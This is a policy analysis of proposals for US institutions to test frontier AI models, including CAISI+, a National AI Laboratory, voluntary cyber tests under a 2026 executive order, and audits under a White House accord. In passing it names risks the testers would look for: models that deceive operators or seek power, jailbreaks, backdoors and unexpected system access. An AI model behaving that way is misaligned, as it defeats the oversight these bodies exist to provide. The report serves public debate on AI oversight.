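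The cluster could be small. O'Brien cited an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced AI chips would be enough to evaluate frontier models, which is about 1% to 3% of the 16,000 chips Meta used to train its Llama 3.1 405B model.

The two published accounts differ on what other departments would contribute. In the full memo, CAISI+ would use the Energy Department's laboratories for less sensitive evaluations and, until it had its own facility, for classified computing. The summary in IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* instead proposes a formal arrangement in which the Energy and Defense departments would provide computers and secure rooms for top-secret work that the Commerce Department "cannot originate". The second version is more realistic because a secure building alone would not give Commerce the authority to handle another department's weapons secrets.

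O'Brien concluded that if the government could not build the SL-5 facility in time, CAISI+ could not safely hold model weights and its evaluations would be severely limited. CAISI+ could still query models through a developer's own systems, but the developer would then control much of the test.

### Staff and confidential information

CAISI+ would recruit 80 to 150 technical staff, roughly as many as Britain's institute has. O'Brien wanted it to use direct hiring, which skips much of the usual federal selection process, and the "excepted service", a category of jobs outside the normal competitive rules. It would offer retention bonuses and the higher pay scales that the government reserves for senior specialists, though the law still caps those scales.

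The IAPS summary also proposes exempting sensitive commercial information from the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records. The act already protects trade secrets and confidential business information, but an agency may have to defend each refusal in court. A specific exemption might reassure companies nervous about handing over unreleased models. Outsiders would also find it harder to check whether CAISI+ had been too lenient with a company, unless the office published enough of its own findings.

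### The first six months and after

IAPS lists seven steps for the first six months:

1. Reserve a minimum amount for CAISI within existing appropriations.
2. Grant the exemption from public records law.
3. Use NIST's ties with the Energy Department's laboratories to get temporary access to classified computers.
4. Start the security research and purchasing process for the SL-5 facility.
5. Work with the White House budget office and the Commerce Department to find initial funding, for example by moving money from other programs.
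6. Turn the voluntary agreements with companies into procedures for getting access to a model in an emergency.
7. Begin the White House study of legal powers.

Officials could begin most of these steps without waiting for Congress. The exemption is harder, because an agency cannot exempt itself from the act.

Between months six and twelve, CAISI+ would put the special hiring rules into effect and set up the director's direct line to the NSC. In the following six months, it would begin building the SL-5 facility and recruiting the technical staff. O'Brien wanted full capacity by early 2027, which left very little time to build a kind of facility that did not yet exist.

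### What it would cost

O'Brien estimated that setup would cost $155 million to $275 million and operation $67 million to $155 million a year. On these estimates, setup and five years of operation would total $490 million to $1.05 billion. The total might be somewhat lower, because the office would not need its full operating budget while it was still hiring and building.

Each year of operation would cost roughly six to 15 times CAISI's regular funding for 2026, and far more than Congress was considering for CAISI a year later. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to codify the office, H.R. 9363, provides $20 million a year. Obernolte thought the office would need about $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. His draft with Lori Trahan had set the same annual sum, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*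 reported.

| | Per year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's regular funding, 2026 | $10–11 million | $50–55 million |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | $100 million |
| President's request for 2027 | $28 million | $140 million |
| Obernolte's estimate | About $100 million | About $500 million |
| CAISI+ | $67–155 million, plus setup | $490 million–$1.05 billion, including setup |

Five years of funding under H.R. 9363 would not pay for the cheapest setup. Obernolte's figure would barely cover the cheapest version of the whole plan.

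O'Brien wanted a multiyear appropriation with its own budget line, which would protect CAISI+ from yearly swings in NIST's funding. If Congress provided too little, he suggested seeking money through a NIST foundation, and he thought partnerships with technology companies could offset some costs. Money from AI companies would be a poor solution for an office that tests their products, because critics could reasonably suspect that it had influenced the results even if it hadn't.

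### Government office or outside research center?

O'Brien does not mention FFRDCs in his memo or explain why he preferred a government office. The Federation of American Scientists itself later published a proposal for an FFRDC, the National AI Laboratory, arguing that no existing federal institution had the necessary "flexibility, scale, and technical depth".

He implies that CAISI already had rigorous evaluations and the trust of companies to build on. There is some evidence for this. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* reports that both companies made security improvements after CAISI's researchers found weaknesses in their systems. But Transformer found that the companies' published safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none by CAISI. The British institute is also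 a government office, so the difference may have more to do with money and political support than with legal form.

**Speed** favors CAISI, which could expand at once, whereas a new FFRDC would first need an operator, a step that took NIST about 17 months for its cybersecurity center. The advantage is smaller for work that requires the SL-5 facility, because either institution would have to wait for it. A quick start also depends on funding, and CAISI received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years.

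An FFRDC has an advantage on **pay** because it can offer salaries above federal limits. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that AI testers could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted CAISI to recruit talented people for temporary "tours of duty" in public service. That could attract researchers who would not accept a government salary for their whole career, but CAISI would keep losing experienced people. Britain's success in hiring suggests that low pay makes recruitment much harder but not impossible.

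CAISI has a modest advantage over a new Commerce FFRDC in working with classified information. It leads a task force that includes experts from the Defense and Energy departments and the National Security Agency. The task force was still growing in May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. A new FFRDC would have to build such relationships and get its staff cleared. Some existing FFRDCs are better placed than either because they already do classified work for the Defense Department, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). Being part of the government does not guarantee access to models. The think tank IFP, which supports a larger role for CAISI, noted that the federal agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still lacked access to Mythos weeks after its release.

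Political change is the plan's greatest weakness. Transformer reported that in April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June the administration stopped the office from publishing its assessments of models. *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, an article on the news aggregator Head Topics, adds that Burns's successor resigned within months and that staff were asked to report informally to a White House office. It also gives the office a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The article's additional claims need confirmation, but the events of April and June show how easily an administration can interfere with the office.

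CAISI+ would be harder to abolish if a law established it, but a president could still replace its director or withhold its reports unless the law prevented this. O'Brien proposed annual reports to Congress, a Government Accountability Office review after three years, and a National Academies study of the center's scientific work. These might reveal interference only after it had done damage. An FFRDC has somewhat more protection because its director and researchers work for the operator, although its sponsor could still change its assignments or withdraw funding.

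### The response in Washington

No official or critic appears to have answered O'Brien's plan publicly, but by 2026 both parties had accepted part of his argument. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363 on June 25, 2026. Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the funding to $100 million, then withdrew it because he did not yet know exactly how much CAISI would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

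Kratsios told the committee in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", but he did not commit to a figure. At the same hearing, he said that total federal research funding would decline in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). A new center would therefore have to compete for less money.

The administration also gave other officials the advisory role that O'Brien wanted for the CAISI+ director. CAISI had no role in the president's AI order of June 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported. On October 4 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, to coordinate AI strategy and, within 120 days, recommend how to oversee the technology. Its three vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department and the government's personnel office, according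 to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that Clayton's group is considering requiring companies to report AI incidents, an idea O'Brien had suggested studying. The task force could help CAISI by getting its findings to the president, but it is temporary and cannot replace the testing staff and secure computers that made up most of O'Brien's plan.

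## The National AI Laboratory proposed for the Commerce Department

The Federation of American Scientists, which published the CAISI+ plan in June 2025, later proposed that the Commerce Department also sponsor a new FFRDC, the National AI Laboratory (NAIL). Krishnan and Hebert had already wanted an FFRDC for AI incidents, but the NAIL memo explains in much more detail how the government could set one up.

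The proposal responds to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. By the Federation's count, nearly two fifths of the plan's recommendations involve the Commerce Department. The department's tasks include developing ways to evaluate models, identifying security risks, promoting exports of American AI and recruiting leading researchers. The Federation doubted that the department could do all this under federal hiring rules.

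### Four missions

NAIL would have four missions:

- Advance the science of AI, especially by developing tests that allow fair comparisons between models and predict how well they will do real tasks.
- Use those tests as a basis for international standards, so that buyers abroad trust American products.
- Find and reduce security risks in American and foreign models. These include jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behavior), leaks of sensitive data and tampering with training data.
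- Judge whether particular AI models or hardware are capable enough to warrant export controls, which restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad.

Some staff would spend years on basic research, while others would evaluate new models as they appeared. The laboratory would also help write purchasing guidelines for federal agencies, track other countries' progress and respond quickly to urgent security problems. Some employees might need security clearances, for example to check whether a model could reveal particular secrets.

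The missions require different specialists. A researcher who can explain why a jailbreak works may know little about computer chips, but the laboratory would need people who understand both subjects to advise on export controls.

### Safety research as support for exports

The Federation presents most of this work as a way to help American companies sell AI. Businesses need to know that a medical assistant will not make harmful recommendations and that an AI agent will not misspend money. Better tests would make them more confident about buying. The tests would also help American officials negotiate international standards, where allies want the United States to lead and rivals are promoting their own methods. People who understand what models can do could also help the government decide which technology to keep from adversaries.

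This argument works well for reliability, because buyers suffer when a product fails, but less well for dangers to other people. A company that buys a chatbot loses little if the same model could help a stranger make a biological weapon, so commercial demand alone would give nobody much reason to test for that.

The Federation includes biological weapons among NAIL's security topics, along with research on making models easier to interpret and control. But it does not discuss models that deceive people or seek power, which O'Brien's evaluators would have looked for. The Commerce Department could neglect those risks and still claim to have built the laboratory as proposed.

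Emphasizing trade was probably a sensible way to approach this administration, which had recently taken "safety" out of CAISI's name. In May 2026, NIST also dropped the word from the name of its consortium of outside organizations, as MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) reported. A laboratory for standards and exports would give the Commerce Department a reason to pay for AI evaluation as part of its ordinary business.

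### A pilot and a full laboratory

NAIL would mostly study models that companies had already trained, whereas Hammond wanted the government to train models more powerful than companies could yet justify. Studying existing models is far cheaper. The Federation estimates that creating an industry-scale model can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while the computing for evaluations and experiments costs millions of dollars a year. Researchers could also train small models from scratch for some experiments.

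The Federation describes two possible sizes for the laboratory. The smaller is a pilot called the Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge (TACK), with dozens of researchers and support staff. It might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, about as much as the National Cybersecurity FFRDC, the Commerce Department's only FFRDC and the fourth smallest in the country. TACK could not cover all four missions, but it could do some useful work early and show whether a larger laboratory was worth the money.

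The full NAIL would cover all four missions and could lead in shaping international standards. The Federation does not give an exact budget but compares the laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and $130 million a year. A laboratory of that size would cost roughly 12 times CAISI's regular funding for 2026 and more than twice the $55 million that Congress directed to all of NIST's AI work.

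### Working with CAISI and a NIST foundation

Under the Federation's plan, an expanded CAISI would oversee NAIL and coordinate standards and technical policy within the government, while NAIL would do the large-scale research. A NIST foundation, a nonprofit that Congress would have to authorize, would raise money from philanthropists and companies, bring outside partners together and run fellowships. It would be modeled on the CDC Foundation, which supports the federal public health agency.

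NASA and its Jet Propulsion Laboratory show how a sponsor and its laboratory can share decisions. The laboratory proposes missions to NASA or competes to run them. In 2011 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended a mission to bring back samples from Mars. NASA decided to send a new rover and assigned the laboratory to build and operate it. The Commerce Department might similarly decide that it needed a reliable test for data leaks and let NAIL's researchers design one.

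Dividing the work between NAIL and CAISI would be harder. CAISI already tests models for security risks and checks the accuracy of benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), according to ExecutiveGov. CAISI might lose the specialists it needed to supervise the laboratory if all this work moved to NAIL, but if CAISI kept it all, the government would be paying two groups to do similar jobs. The Federation suggests that the two frequently exchange information and perhaps staff. That would help CAISI keep up with the research, although officials who hoped to work at the laboratory might be reluctant to criticize it.

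CAISI also holds the voluntary agreements with AI companies and has renegotiated some of them to reflect the Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The Federation does not explain how NAIL would get unreleased models. Companies would presumably have to let CAISI share those models with the laboratory's operator, and they could refuse.

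### Could NAIL pay enough?

Pay is one of the main reasons for choosing an FFRDC, but the budget comparison undermines this argument. If the Software Engineering Institute spends $130 million and employs 700 people, it has about $186,000 per person, which has to cover benefits, computers, offices and travel as well as salaries. Average pay must therefore be considerably lower.

Most federal salaries are capped at a little under $200,000 a year. The Federation's comparison with industry implies that new PhDs at AI companies often receive roughly $400,000, and senior researchers about $1 million or more. The Software Engineering Institute's whole budget per person is less than half of what a new PhD at one of these companies receives.

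NAIL could pay a few people much more than the rest, for example by spending $30 million on 50 leading researchers at $600,000 each. That would leave $100 million, or about $154,000 for each of the other 650 employees, to cover their pay and all other expenses, including computing. NAIL could also hire fewer people, but at $400,000 each, 325 employees would take up the full $130 million and leave nothing for computing.

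Federal law also limits how much of a contractor employee's compensation the government will normally reimburse. The limit is more than three times the cap on most federal salaries, so NAIL could match a typical offer to a new PhD. The limit would generally be too low for the senior researchers, unless the operator paid the difference from other funds.

TACK might actually have more money per person than the full laboratory. The Federation gives only approximate figures, but a pilot with 60 employees and $30 million a year would have $500,000 for each. Other plans and organizations for testing AI also have much higher budgets in relation to their staff:

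| | Staff | Yearly budget | Budget per person counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software Engineering Institute | About 700 in all | $130 million | $186,000 |
| TACK, using the example above | 60 in all | $30 million | $500,000 |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million | Less than £660,000 |
| CAISI+ | 80–150 technical staff | $67–155 million | About $840,000–$1.03 million |

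The last two rows overstate the difference because they count only technical staff, while the budgets also cover other staff. Even so, the Software Engineering Institute is probably a poor guide to the cost of a frontier AI laboratory. At TACK's $500,000 per person, a laboratory with 700 employees would cost $350 million a year.

The Federation hopes that research freedom will make up for some of the difference in pay, and notes that many top industry researchers have looked for university positions despite much lower salaries. NAIL might attract some of them, especially those who want to study how models work or develop better ways of measuring them.

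But a testing laboratory cannot offer as much freedom as a university. Contracts from the Commerce Department and NIST would determine NAIL's priorities, and some staff would have to evaluate new models on a schedule. They might also be unable to publish their most interesting results, such as a way to extract weapons information from a model whose developer has not yet fixed the flaw.

The alternative is to make government jobs more attractive. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* calls better recruitment and retention a "presumed" benefit of these centers. IFP testified in April 2025 that NIST already had flexible hiring powers and relatively high pay scales. CAISI is using offices in Washington and San Francisco, close to many AI companies, to recruit engineers and scientists directly.

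*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, agrees with the Federation that pay caps and slow hiring put the government at a disadvantage, but proposes a different solution. It asks Congress for a special authority to hire "Highly Qualified AI Experts" and for a part-time reserve of technology workers. These changes could help CAISI without a new institution, but they would need legislation, while the Commerce Department could found an FFRDC under existing rules.

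### How independent would NAIL be?

NAIL's researchers would work for an outside operator, which would give them some protection if they found a serious flaw in a popular model and its developer or the White House wanted to keep it secret.

However, the Commerce Department would have a conflict of interest. It would want NAIL to help American companies sell AI abroad, and a bad test result could cost one of those companies a sale. The department might publicize flaws in Chinese models much more readily than flaws in American ones. That bias would eventually keep NAIL from helping American companies sell abroad, because foreign buyers would have little reason to trust a laboratory that criticized only its country's competitors.

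The department could also avoid an awkward result by not ordering the test. Under the Federation's proposal, federal agencies would request work from NAIL, and the appropriate Commerce offices would approve it. The Federation wants researchers to be free to explore difficult questions and identify new topics, but it does not say how much they could spend without approval. A sponsoring agreement could solve much of this problem by reserving part of the budget for research the laboratory chooses and guaranteeing its right to publish.

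Company shares are another difficulty. The Federation notes that some top researchers own equity in private companies, which complicates government employment. Mahmood likewise complains about rules that require some officials to sell investments. Researchers at an FFRDC might avoid the civil service's version of these rules, but a tester who owns part of an AI company has an obvious interest in its success and its rivals' failure. NAIL would need strict rules of its own, which would deter some of the recruits the Federation hopes to attract.

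### Meeting the founding conditions

The Federation gives a reasonable but not fully convincing answer on each of the four conditions that matter most for an AI laboratory.

The sponsor of a new FFRDC must show that existing sources cannot meet its needs effectively. The Federation argues that existing FFRDCs work on different problems. The Software Engineering Institute has deep AI expertise but serves the Defense Department. The National Cybersecurity FFRDC deals with security rather than general model evaluation, and laboratories such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley mainly use AI to make scientific discoveries. Companies and universities do some relevant research, but the Federation considers it insufficient and wants the government to have experts who act in the public interest.

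This shows only that existing centers are busy with other work. They might still be able to do what the Commerce Department needs. The department could pay one of them to evaluate models if the work fit the center's mission and the center's sponsor agreed. NAIAC concluded in 2023 that several FFRDCs already had suitable missions and skills for its rapid response team. NAIL would have a broader job than that team, which strengthens the Federation's case, but Commerce officials would still have to explain why they could not expand CAISI or give an existing center a new task.

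The government also needs enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work. The Federation assigns this job to CAISI, which reportedly has less than a third as many staff as Britain's AI Security Institute. A few dozen officials could therefore be supervising up to 700 researchers while running their own tests. They could check the most important studies closely but would have to trust the laboratory on much of the rest.

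CAISI would find it difficult to defend a much larger laboratory because its leadership is unstable and it has trouble keeping its own place in the government. After dropping Collin Burns in April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. A Commerce spokesperson later declined to answer Axios's questions about CAISI's absence from the June AI order.

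The pilot would ease the oversight problem but not remove it. Even TACK, at $30 million a year, would have nearly three times CAISI's regular 2026 funding. The Federation also wants CAISI expanded, so the department would have to fund both at once.

On the condition of steady support, the Federation acknowledges that NAIL may need continuing help from congressional appropriators, depending on its size. The full laboratory would cost about 15% of the $854 million the president requested for all of NIST in 2027. Unless the department paid for it from another account, NIST's other programs would have to shrink further. A smaller laboratory's funding would be easier to protect from year to year.

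The Federation believes that many universities and nonprofits have relevant expertise, including some nonprofits that specialize in measuring AI, but it does not recommend an operator for NAIL. A specialist group might understand frontier models well but have no experience managing hundreds of people and classified work. A large university could manage the laboratory more easily, but it might also receive research money from the companies whose models NAIL would test. The department would have to weigh these problems when it compared bids.

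### The timetable

The Federation wanted the Commerce Department to establish NAIL within two years. The Federation says the plan must go through a 90-day public notice period and a review by the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, part of the White House budget office.

The notice period is only a small part of the process. If the department published its first notice in January 2027 and the process took 17 months, as it did for NIST's cybersecurity center, NAIL would have an operator by about June 2028. The operator would still have to hire researchers, set up computers and arrange access to models.

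The Federation estimates that a new center can go from notice to full operation in 12 to 18 months, based on an example from the Department of Homeland Security, which announced a systems engineering center on April 3, 2008, and chose MITRE to operate it in 2009. But that center succeeded an earlier one, so the department already had experience sponsoring such a center. Judging by NIST's experience, 18 months looks optimistic for bringing a large AI laboratory to full operation.

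A pilot could start producing results sooner because it would need fewer people and less equipment. It would not save much time on the paperwork, since TACK would also be an FFRDC and have to meet the same founding conditions. If the department later expanded TACK into the full NAIL, the operator and basic agreements would already be in place.

The schedule also creates a political problem. An agreement that began in June 2028 could run for five years, but President Trump's term ends in January 2029, so the next administration would control the laboratory's funding for most of the agreement. NAIL might have to persuade a new commerce secretary that the country needed it for other reasons if its main justification was still Trump's AI Action Plan.

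### What the Commerce Department did instead

The Commerce Department appears to have taken no formal steps to found NAIL or TACK by December 2026. Meanwhile, NIST expanded its AI work in other ways, some of which overlap with the laboratory's intended missions.

In May 2026 it widened the purpose of its AI consortium to include measurement, innovation and adoption. The consortium, which had grown to more than 280 organizations, now has six groups working on subjects such as evaluation methods, documentation and chemical and biological security. The consortium could help NAIL develop standards that industry would accept. But its members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so it would be a poor substitute for an independent laboratory that tests those companies' models.

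NIST also introduced a testing platform, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. Keeping test data private makes it harder for developers to train their models on the answers. The platform could do part of NAIL's measurement work, but it would not give the government hundreds of researchers to investigate why models fail. NIST is pursuing other AI projects in manufacturing and cybersecurity with MITRE.

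These efforts make the first founding condition harder to meet, because each gives the department another existing source that it would have to compare with a new FFRDC.

The May 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service's report on FFRDCs (Gallo, 2026) lists broader congressional concerns about these centers: weak agency oversight, competition with private firms for research funding, contracts awarded without competition, and work that drifts beyond a center's mission. Mission drift could easily become a problem for NAIL, because its proposed work extends from basic AI research to export controls and workforce training. Private testing companies might also object if a government-funded laboratory offered similar services.

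As well as proposing a new laboratory, FAS supported strengthening existing government AI institutions. It had asked the administration to do so earlier in 2025, and the NAIL memo also supports a larger CAISI. Appropriators were still giving CAISI about $10 million a year, and expanding it was a much smaller commitment than founding a laboratory beside it.

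## Using existing research centers, auditors and voluntary tests instead, 2025 and 2026

By December 2026 the Trump administration had funded new AI centers, mainly to help industry use AI. To check frontier models, it relied on voluntary tests by the security agencies and on auditors the companies would hire themselves. Outside groups proposed stronger ways to use existing bodies, and OpenAI wanted Congress to make testing by CAISI compulsory.

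### The NIST and MITRE centers

On December 22, 2025, NIST announced that it would pay MITRE, the nonprofit that runs its federally funded cybersecurity research center, $20 million to set up two AI centers. The AI Economic Security Center for U.S. Manufacturing Productivity will help American factories make high-value products more efficiently. The AI Economic Security Center to Secure U.S. Critical Infrastructure from Cyberthreats will work on detecting attacks as they happen, automating the response and predicting failures, according to MITRE (2025). Both will develop AI agents and encourage companies to adopt them.

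The centers seem to be a separate project from the cybersecurity FFRDC, with the same contractor, MITRE. Neither NIST nor MITRE says that they belong to the FFRDC, and MITRE describes them as "building on its role" as the FFRDC's operator. A manufacturing center would also be an odd fit for an institution founded for cybersecurity.

Frontier model safety is at most a small part of the centers' mission. NIST expects them to develop evaluations that help counter adversaries' use of AI and reduce the risks of relying on insecure AI, but it describes testing frontier models separately, as CAISI's job. The award is about twice CAISI's regular annual funding. At the same time, NIST was planning a manufacturing institute that would receive up to $70 million over five years. NIST was evidently able to start AI centers with a familiar contractor, but it chose to focus them on other subjects.

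### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The Defense Department acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The three departments must consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI. The consulting role was a late addition, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

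A company that volunteers would go through three steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
2. If the model qualifies, the company gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The company and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities.

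A draft from May had allowed the government up to 90 days, and BGR reports that some industry officials wanted 14.

The test has no failing score. A high score earns a designation, which leads to the 30-day review and the early release to partners. The company can then release the model to everyone. The order bars any interpretation that would create a licensing or preclearance requirement.

This is a reasonable way to handle hacking, because a model that finds weaknesses in software can also help defenders fix them, and a few weeks' head start is valuable. It would do much less against a model that could help make a biological weapon or deceive its operators, since neither danger has a quick fix. The order doesn't cover those risks and, like Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, could miss dangers from models that a company uses internally before release.

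The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other weaknesses. Developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and 30 days may not be enough to find the risks. Government computers holding sensitive details about several companies' models would attract attackers. The order also provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funds for a clearinghouse the order created to coordinate software repairs.

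Outside this voluntary process, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. A company deciding whether to volunteer for testing would therefore have to consider what officials might do with the results, even though the order gives them no power to block a release.

### The secret framework of August

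The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline. A White House official confirmed this but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

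Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even say who took part. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model and that the process was "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders cannot tell what the testers found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

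The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, as Blair and Hague argued for Sentinel. But it could publish the rules for taking part and a list of the models it had tested without revealing any questions. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to release the framework.

The secrecy may also favor large companies. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of an early preview. Critics also worry about the choice of trusted partners, because early access to a powerful model is commercially valuable. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that the government's role could allow "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking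 30-day government access to frontier models*. The Defense Department had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defense contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued.

### Auditors under the White House accord

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI). The one-page document calls for each company to have internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to check that the company fixes its problems. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* notes that none of this is enforceable.

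Officials and the companies agreed at a meeting on December 3 that each company is to form its safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. By January 31, 2027, each company should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and its board committee should have met to review its compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

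The accord covers hacking, and its controls should also keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, as it would under the FRONTIER Act. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) points out that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them, and that the administration has not explained how it will monitor the accord.

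### Defense research centers as assessors

On October 9, 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, Mingyan Liu's plan to strengthen the June order. Liu objects that the NSA both helps write the tests and decides which models meet the threshold, and warns that an unchecked mistake could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through.

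Liu wants the Defense Department to assign the testing to FFRDCs that already do classified work. The candidates are the Software Engineering Institute, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, and the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. The process would work as follows:

1. The agencies responsible under the order write the classified tests.
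2. A developer volunteers a model. The Defense Department assigns it to a suitable center, and the developer gives the center direct access under confidentiality and security rules.
3. The center tests the model on isolated computers and keeps complete records.
4. It sends the government a classified report on whether the model exceeds each threshold, with an "undetermined" rating for unclear cases.
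5. The NSA director uses the report to make the final decision.

The Defense Department would pay an estimated $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. It could begin with a smaller one-year pilot. FAS suggests that 38 to 58 full-time staff could handle the work, including 20 to 30 who would carry out 15 to 30 evaluations a year. Congress limits how much FFRDC staff time the department can buy, but this work would use less than 1% of the current limit. Liu calls the staffing estimate hypothetical because the department does not publish how it divides its FFRDC staff among projects.

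These numbers come to roughly $530,000 to $860,000 a year per staff member, including computing, or about three to five times the Software Engineering Institute's budget per employee.

The centers would be largely independent of AI companies, because their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work and the government pays them. They would be less independent of the NSA, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the center, pay it and receive its report. Liu accepts that the separation is imperfect but thinks it is much better than letting the NSA check its own work. A written report from another organization would at least make it harder for the director to ignore an awkward result without leaving a record.

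Liu also hopes outside testing would persuade more companies to volunteer. It might help a little, but the tests would stay classified, so companies still could not see the standard their models had to meet.

Under the second part of the plan, NIST would publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners, such as an important role in critical infrastructure and enough security to protect the model. A commercial relationship with the developer could not be the reason for choosing a partner. Drafting the criteria would cost about $2.5 million, and updating them would cost less than $1 million a year. As a warning, Liu cites a cybersecurity partnership that CISA started in 2021 without clear membership criteria. Its first members were mostly large technology and security companies, and CISA's own advisory committee later asked for clearer rules.

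Liu's plan is in tension with the Federation's earlier case for the National AI Laboratory, which relied partly on the claim that existing FFRDCs work on different problems. The two are compatible if the Defense Department's centers test only for hacking and the new laboratory studies everything else. But if four existing centers were already available to test frontier models, the Commerce Department would find it harder to show that no existing center could meet its needs.

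### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

Eleven days earlier, the Federation of American Scientists had published *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), a plan for private auditors by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh. They object that AI safety claims depend on tests by the companies themselves or by evaluators the companies pick. They want a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditing firms and assign one to each audit. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to the clearinghouse, which would use some of the money to help new auditing firms enter the market.

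The clearinghouse would remove much of the conflict of interest in the White House accord and the FRONTIER Act, because a company couldn't replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. However, it would depend on large payments from the few frontier developers, and if one of them threatened to leave, every auditor's income would be at risk. A compulsory fee would solve this problem but would need more support in Congress.

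Voluntary membership also limits auditors' access. The clearinghouse could require members to open their models and records to the assigned auditor, but a company that disliked the terms could decline to join.

Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors to a government testing agency partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. This is a serious objection to putting all testing in an office like CAISI, but it also applies to the clearinghouse, since an administration that could influence a testing agency could also influence who gets accredited. Dividing the work among several auditing firms would make it harder, though not impossible, to suppress a particular finding.

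### OpenAI's federal blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the day Trump signed the June order, calls for Congress to establish CAISI in law, fund it adequately, and give it flexible hiring powers and access to classified computers. CAISI's director would report to the commerce secretary or another cabinet-level official. Once CAISI was ready, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release.

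CAISI would examine what each model could do, how well its safeguards worked and how risky the finished product was. It could recommend changes but not block the release. The developer would publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Large developers would also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they were following their own safety rules. The most advanced developers would also undergo periodic technical assessments by organizations that CAISI had certified. These would cover models in internal use, the security of model weights, and progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI. CAISI could give grants to new assessment organizations.

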